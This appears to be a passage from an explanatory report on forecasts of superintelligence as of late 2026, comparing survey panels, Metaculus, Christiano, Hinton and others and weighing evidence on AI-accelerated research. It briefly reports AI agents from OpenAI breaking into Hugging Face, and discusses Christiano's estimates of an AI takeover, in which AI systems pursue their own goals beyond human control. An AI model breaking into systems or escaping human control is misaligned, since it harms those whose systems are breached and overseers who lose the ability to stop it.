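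This is a strong objection to the idea of a sealed machine that grows more intelligent just by thinking about itself, but a weaker one to what laboratories do. Their agents get new information from outside the model by running code on real chips, measuring how long it takes and reading other researchers' papers. Whether this is self-improvement depends on what counts as the "self", since a model that helps to train a separate successor is not improving itself. METR's evidence concerns the whole laboratory of people, models and computers, which does improve itself, as laboratories did before language models existed.

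### Which links have evidence

| Link from faster research to superintelligence | State of the evidence in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Good evidence from one company, though much of it is secret |
| AI's help keeps up with harder discoveries | Rough estimates on both sides of the line |
| Progress spreads from gradable tasks to all cognitive work | Mostly assumed; the few tests of open-ended research count against it so far |
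| Laboratories can tell real improvements from false ones | Good evidence for code and mathematics, little elsewhere |
| Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of new chips | Assumed at the scale that a one-year forecast requires |

A forecast of superintelligence within a year will be right only if every link in the table holds quickly. If each of the last four had an independent 70% chance of doing so, the chance of all four doing so would be 24%. The links are probably not independent, though. A learning method as efficient as a person's would help AI with messy work and reduce its need for chips, so success on one link would make success on others more likely. Longer forecasts could still come true after a failure that ruled out superintelligence within a year. If AI's help stops compounding but the pace stays at twice the old rate, laboratories will still make ten years of ordinary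 progress by late 2031.

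## Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The questions in Section 8 are still open, so anyone who names a date for superintelligence has to guess some of the answers. Forecasts current at the end of 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters guess differently and partly because they are predicting different milestones.

The most recent forecasts come from large panels. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) in April and May 2026. It published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts published its fourth survey of AI researchers in 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, had 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters in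 July on each of two questions about general AI.

Individuals and small groups mostly give earlier dates. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave his forecast in June in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) summarises an August interview with Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years and thought it could come within a few, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's prediction from November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) repeats OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is not a forecast. The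 AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano gave their newest forecasts after METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |
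| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence: every task done better and more cheaply than by people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AGI: able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
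| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | None | 90% by 2036 |
| Greenblatt | August 2026 | Superintelligence | AI research fully automated, perhaps by 2030–31 | Possibly 2032–33 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", which includes robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Patel | November 2026 | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | None | By 2030 |
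| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, under human supervision | Company target | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
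| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence: much better than humans at almost everything | Development does not slow | About 1 in 3 within a year |

### Reading the panels' dates

An AI that beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but made a mediocre therapist would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding standard for AGI. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is first built.

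The date of 2050 is a median only for futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so they implied roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and their median without the condition would be later. (This is approximate, because both numbers are medians across the panel.)

The date forecast in AI Impacts' surveys moved from 2047 to 2042 in about fourteen months. The later forecast was published in 2026, but respondents answered in 2024, before METR had published its time-horizon trend and before any of the company figures in Section 5 existed.

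Metaculus is unusual because its date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even as the models improved quickly. That question requires a single system to pass a basic Turing test, do well on a test of what pronouns refer to and on school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus's harder question also requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car when given suitable robotic hardware. Laboratories have little commercial reason to attempt either combination, so some forecasters may have moved their dates because they doubt that anyone will run the tests, rather than because they doubt the models' abilities.

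A forecast date can also move later without any bad news. Suppose that in July 2025 a forecaster gave the milestone a 20% chance by July 2026, 50% by July 2027 and 60% by July 2028. If it has not happened by July 2026, she has to rescale the remaining 80% of her probability to 100%. Half of that 80% falls before July 2028, because her original forecast rose from 20% to 60% over those two years. Her median therefore moves from July 2027 to July 2028, though she has learned only that an event she thought unlikely in the first year did not occur. The same adjustment will push back many of the forecasts for 2027 if the milestone is not reached that year.

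### The forecasts that moved in November

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Eli Lifland as writing that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also thought one would probably arrive in 2027. An update a few months earlier had shortened the group's dates only slightly. When the group published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) in December, it forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian.

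Lifland said METR's report was the biggest influence on the new dates. If METR's finding was right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of the acceleration in benchmark trends and other measures at only about 4%.

thezvi points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research this year by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3, so at the low end its finding would hardly be news to Greenblatt, and a three-year revision would be a strong reaction to it. thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but complains that forecasters should have made much of it months earlier, since METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying. He puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year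 as the expected outcome.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved security and monitoring. A longer pause, or one across the industry, would make the 2027 forecasts wrong even if the reasoning behind them was sound.

### What Christiano said

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series that Hinton hosts, in Toronto over three nights from 9 November. He opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He also says that any figure for the risk is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or comparable past event supports one.

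*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after about 20 months, in mid-2028. Christiano did not say the annual chance would stay constant, and on his account it could rise quickly once AI research is automated.

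He said he had recently changed his mind because AI systems had become much better at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because METR and Anthropic had reported a doubled pace. In his second lecture, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

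Christiano also reaches a short timeline without an intelligence explosion. He suggested that four more years of progress like that since 2018 could produce, by about 2030, billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. People who reject the feedback loop therefore still have to explain why the ordinary trend would fall short of that, and Christiano said there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years. But nobody knows how much more progress AI needs to gain the abilities it still lacks.

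His estimates suggest that he became more worried about the near future between September and November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) gives his September estimate of a catastrophic loss of control as 15% over three years. In November he said the risk over the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%. He also spoke that month of "something like a coin flip", but this was for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, and he hopes the real figure is much lower. Treating the change as a jump from 15% to 50% would therefore greatly overstate it.

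### Hinton's dates since 2023

Hinton's forecast has changed less than his recent interviews suggest. In October 2023 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that AI might reason better than people in five years. In December 2024, in a BBC interview reported in *Geoffrey Hinton avertizează*, he said most experts expected AI to become smarter than people, probably within 20 years. tportal's *'Kum AI-ja' upozorava* gives his range in August 2025 as 5 to 20 years. In November 2026 he told *Firing Line* that it would take 3 to 10 years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

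| When | What Hinton said | As a date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| October 2023 | Perhaps 5 years until AI reasons better than people | 2028 |
| December 2024 | Most experts say probably within 20 years | By 2044 |
| August 2025 | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
| November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

The near end of Hinton's range for when AI will overtake people has stayed within two years of 2028, while the far end has moved from the mid-2040s to 2036. He has become more confident that it will happen fairly soon, but the earliest date he takes seriously is no closer than it was in 2023.

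The 18-month figure is Hinton's account of what Christiano said. On 11 November, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026), Hinton said he had been telling people that AI would get smarter than us and that it "might happen within 10 years". Then he went to Christiano's lectures and heard that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called terrifying. BetaKit reports Christiano's words about a takeover as "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". Hinton's "this stuff" covers both AI becoming smarter than people and AI seizing control. Hinton also leaves out that Christiano was describing a risk, not the most likely date. A reader who sees only Hinton's remark could easily conclude that one of them expects superintelligence by the spring of 2028. Christiano's one-in-three estimate isn't far from that, but he gave it elsewhere and made it conditional.

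Hinton said he would pass the message on to government leaders that Friday, when he was due to brief the 27 leaders of the European Union in Dublin at their first summit devoted to AI. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* includes accounts from two people who were there. The Irish premier, Micheál Martin, said Hinton argued strongly for global regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said he set out the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI". Neither mentioned a date in the remarks LBC reports, so it's unclear whether Hinton gave the leaders the 18-month figure.

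### Reasons to expect slower progress

Ramez Naam has the most direct evidence for a longer timeline, because he compares forecasts with work inside AI companies. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates of these task lengths, or horizons, based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which would delay the forecasts by only about 20 months if the real horizon doubled every four months, as benchmark horizons have recently. Naam's case for a much longer delay depends on his other finding, that the horizon on OpenAI's work grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. That period is short, and OpenAI changed its method partway through.

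He also cites work by Imas and Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Spending can't keep accelerating for long. Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord argues that laboratories made much of their recent progress by expanding reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, and that further gains from either need enormous amounts of computing power. Alexander, whose median for AGI is 2034, lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among his reasons for a later date. Two or three years of data should test these arguments.

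Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting in the world, and that AI needs an internal model of how the world responds to actions. He could well be right about robots and everyday physical judgement, but his argument is less convincing for AI research, where agents can act on code and see what happens. Even if language models can't reach human-level intelligence, they might speed up the search for whatever replaces them.

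Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI models could not keep learning after training and were weak at using computers. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C.* recounts that by December Karpathy had tried the new coding agents and was comparing their effect on programming to a magnitude 9 earthquake. He did not withdraw his ten-year estimate, though some people took the comparison as a reversal. He was describing a change in his own profession, which could happen well before AI can do everyone else's job.

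In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, noted in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. A year later, Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Marcus may still be right about the decade, but he can no longer cite Kokotajlo's agreement as support. The change in forecast does not affect his other argument, that the logic of *AI 2027* was thin.

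Others expect powerful AI to take time to have an effect. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian in January that many people had lengthened their timelines as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were, and that the world's "enormous inertia" would delay change. Alexander, who estimates this delay separately, gives only an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Such delays affect jobs and institutions, so they give little reason to doubt a forecast of what a laboratory could build.

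Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that Hinton's 10% risk of human extinction was "not grounded on science" and that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Hinton did make a famous bad prediction in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. But the earliest date he has given for AI overtaking people is 2028, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. Huang gave no forecast of his own in the remarks Freedom Bunker quotes, and a slowdown in AI development would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

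### How far "from decades to a few years" holds

Hinton told Congress that predictions for superintelligence had gone from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now said only a few years. The best check on the first claim is the AI Impacts survey, which has asked AI researchers the same question since 2016. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and about 17 years away in December 2024. Of that 28-year drop, 19 years came from revised forecasts and 9 from the passage of time. The typical researcher's forecast did fall from several decades to between 10 and 20 years, as Hinton said.

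That forecast is for machines that match or beat people at every task, but Hinton was talking about superintelligence, which the broad panels still place decades away. In 2023 the respondents gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within 30 years of reaching the first milestone. If they still think so, their forecasts imply at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2072.

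"Only a few years" describes the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Christiano and some people at the AI companies. Hinton's "many" is a fair word for them, though medians don't show how many researchers agree. The panels don't treat short timelines as absurd either. Even in 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. Much of the dispute is over whether a very early arrival is unlikely or about as likely as not.

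Changing definitions exaggerate the shift in forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be superhuman at AI research, but thezvi counts it as a form of superintelligence. Hinton, in an October interview reported by Common Dreams, said "superintelligence" had a very clear meaning, "smarter than people", which is a lower standard than greatly exceeding the best of them. Comparing an old forecast for superintelligence in Good's sense with a new one for an AI researcher therefore overstates how much anyone's opinion has changed. Definitions don't explain the whole shift, though, because AI Impacts kept its wording and its date still moved 19 years.

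The short forecasts are also less independent than they look. METR's assessment of one company was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates and one of Christiano's two reasons for his. Christiano then alarmed Hinton, who set off to warn the leaders of the European Union. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who wrote the assessment with two others, had also worked on the September model that many people use to interpret it. If METR's factor of two turns out to be nearer 1.3, several prominent forecasts will all have to move to later dates. Good forecasters should all respond to an important piece of evidence, so the overlap doesn't make them wrong, but the agreement of four worried experts may be little stronger as evidence than a single source.

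News coverage favours the most frightening forecasts. *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (Linda Ikeji's Blog, 2026) attributes its headline claim to Hinton, but the three-year figure came from Christiano, who spoke of a high risk of takeover. Its last paragraph says that these are personal assessments, not established predictions, but few people who see the headline will read that far. A panel median of 2050 with a condition attached makes a poor headline. In 2025, Marcus complained that podcasters he thought the White House listened to would not let him reply to *AI 2027*. He is well known himself, but an official who listens mainly to interviews with forecasters would probably get a much earlier date than one who reads surveys.

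The panels may be wrong, since forecasters have underestimated AI before. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts expected the medal to take about eight years, and it took three. If their 24-year forecast for AGI is too long by the same factor, AGI would arrive in about 2035. That calculation rests on a single milestone in an area with checkable answers, where AI has improved fastest. Still, even a correction that large would not shorten the panel's forecast to two or three years.

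Forecasters with short timelines have predicted both too much progress and too little. Progress in 2025 ran at about two-thirds of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, but progress in 2026 was faster than Kokotajlo expected. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says this came true at Anthropic, but it did not happen across the industry, and thezvi, who is sympathetic to short timelines, calls the prediction "clearly wrong". No group has a record of forecasting superintelligence itself, so there is no strong reason to adopt either side's date outright. The panels probably underestimate progress on tasks with clear answers, and the forecasters with short timelines probably assume too readily that other abilities will keep up.

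Soon after the Washington briefing, Hinton made a more careful version of his claim in a paper with scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026), the paper says some experts think AI research could be fully automated within the next few years, but it treats an intelligence explosion as uncertain. Limits on hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could each prevent one. The paper's version describes the forecasts of late 2026 better than the one he gave Congress.
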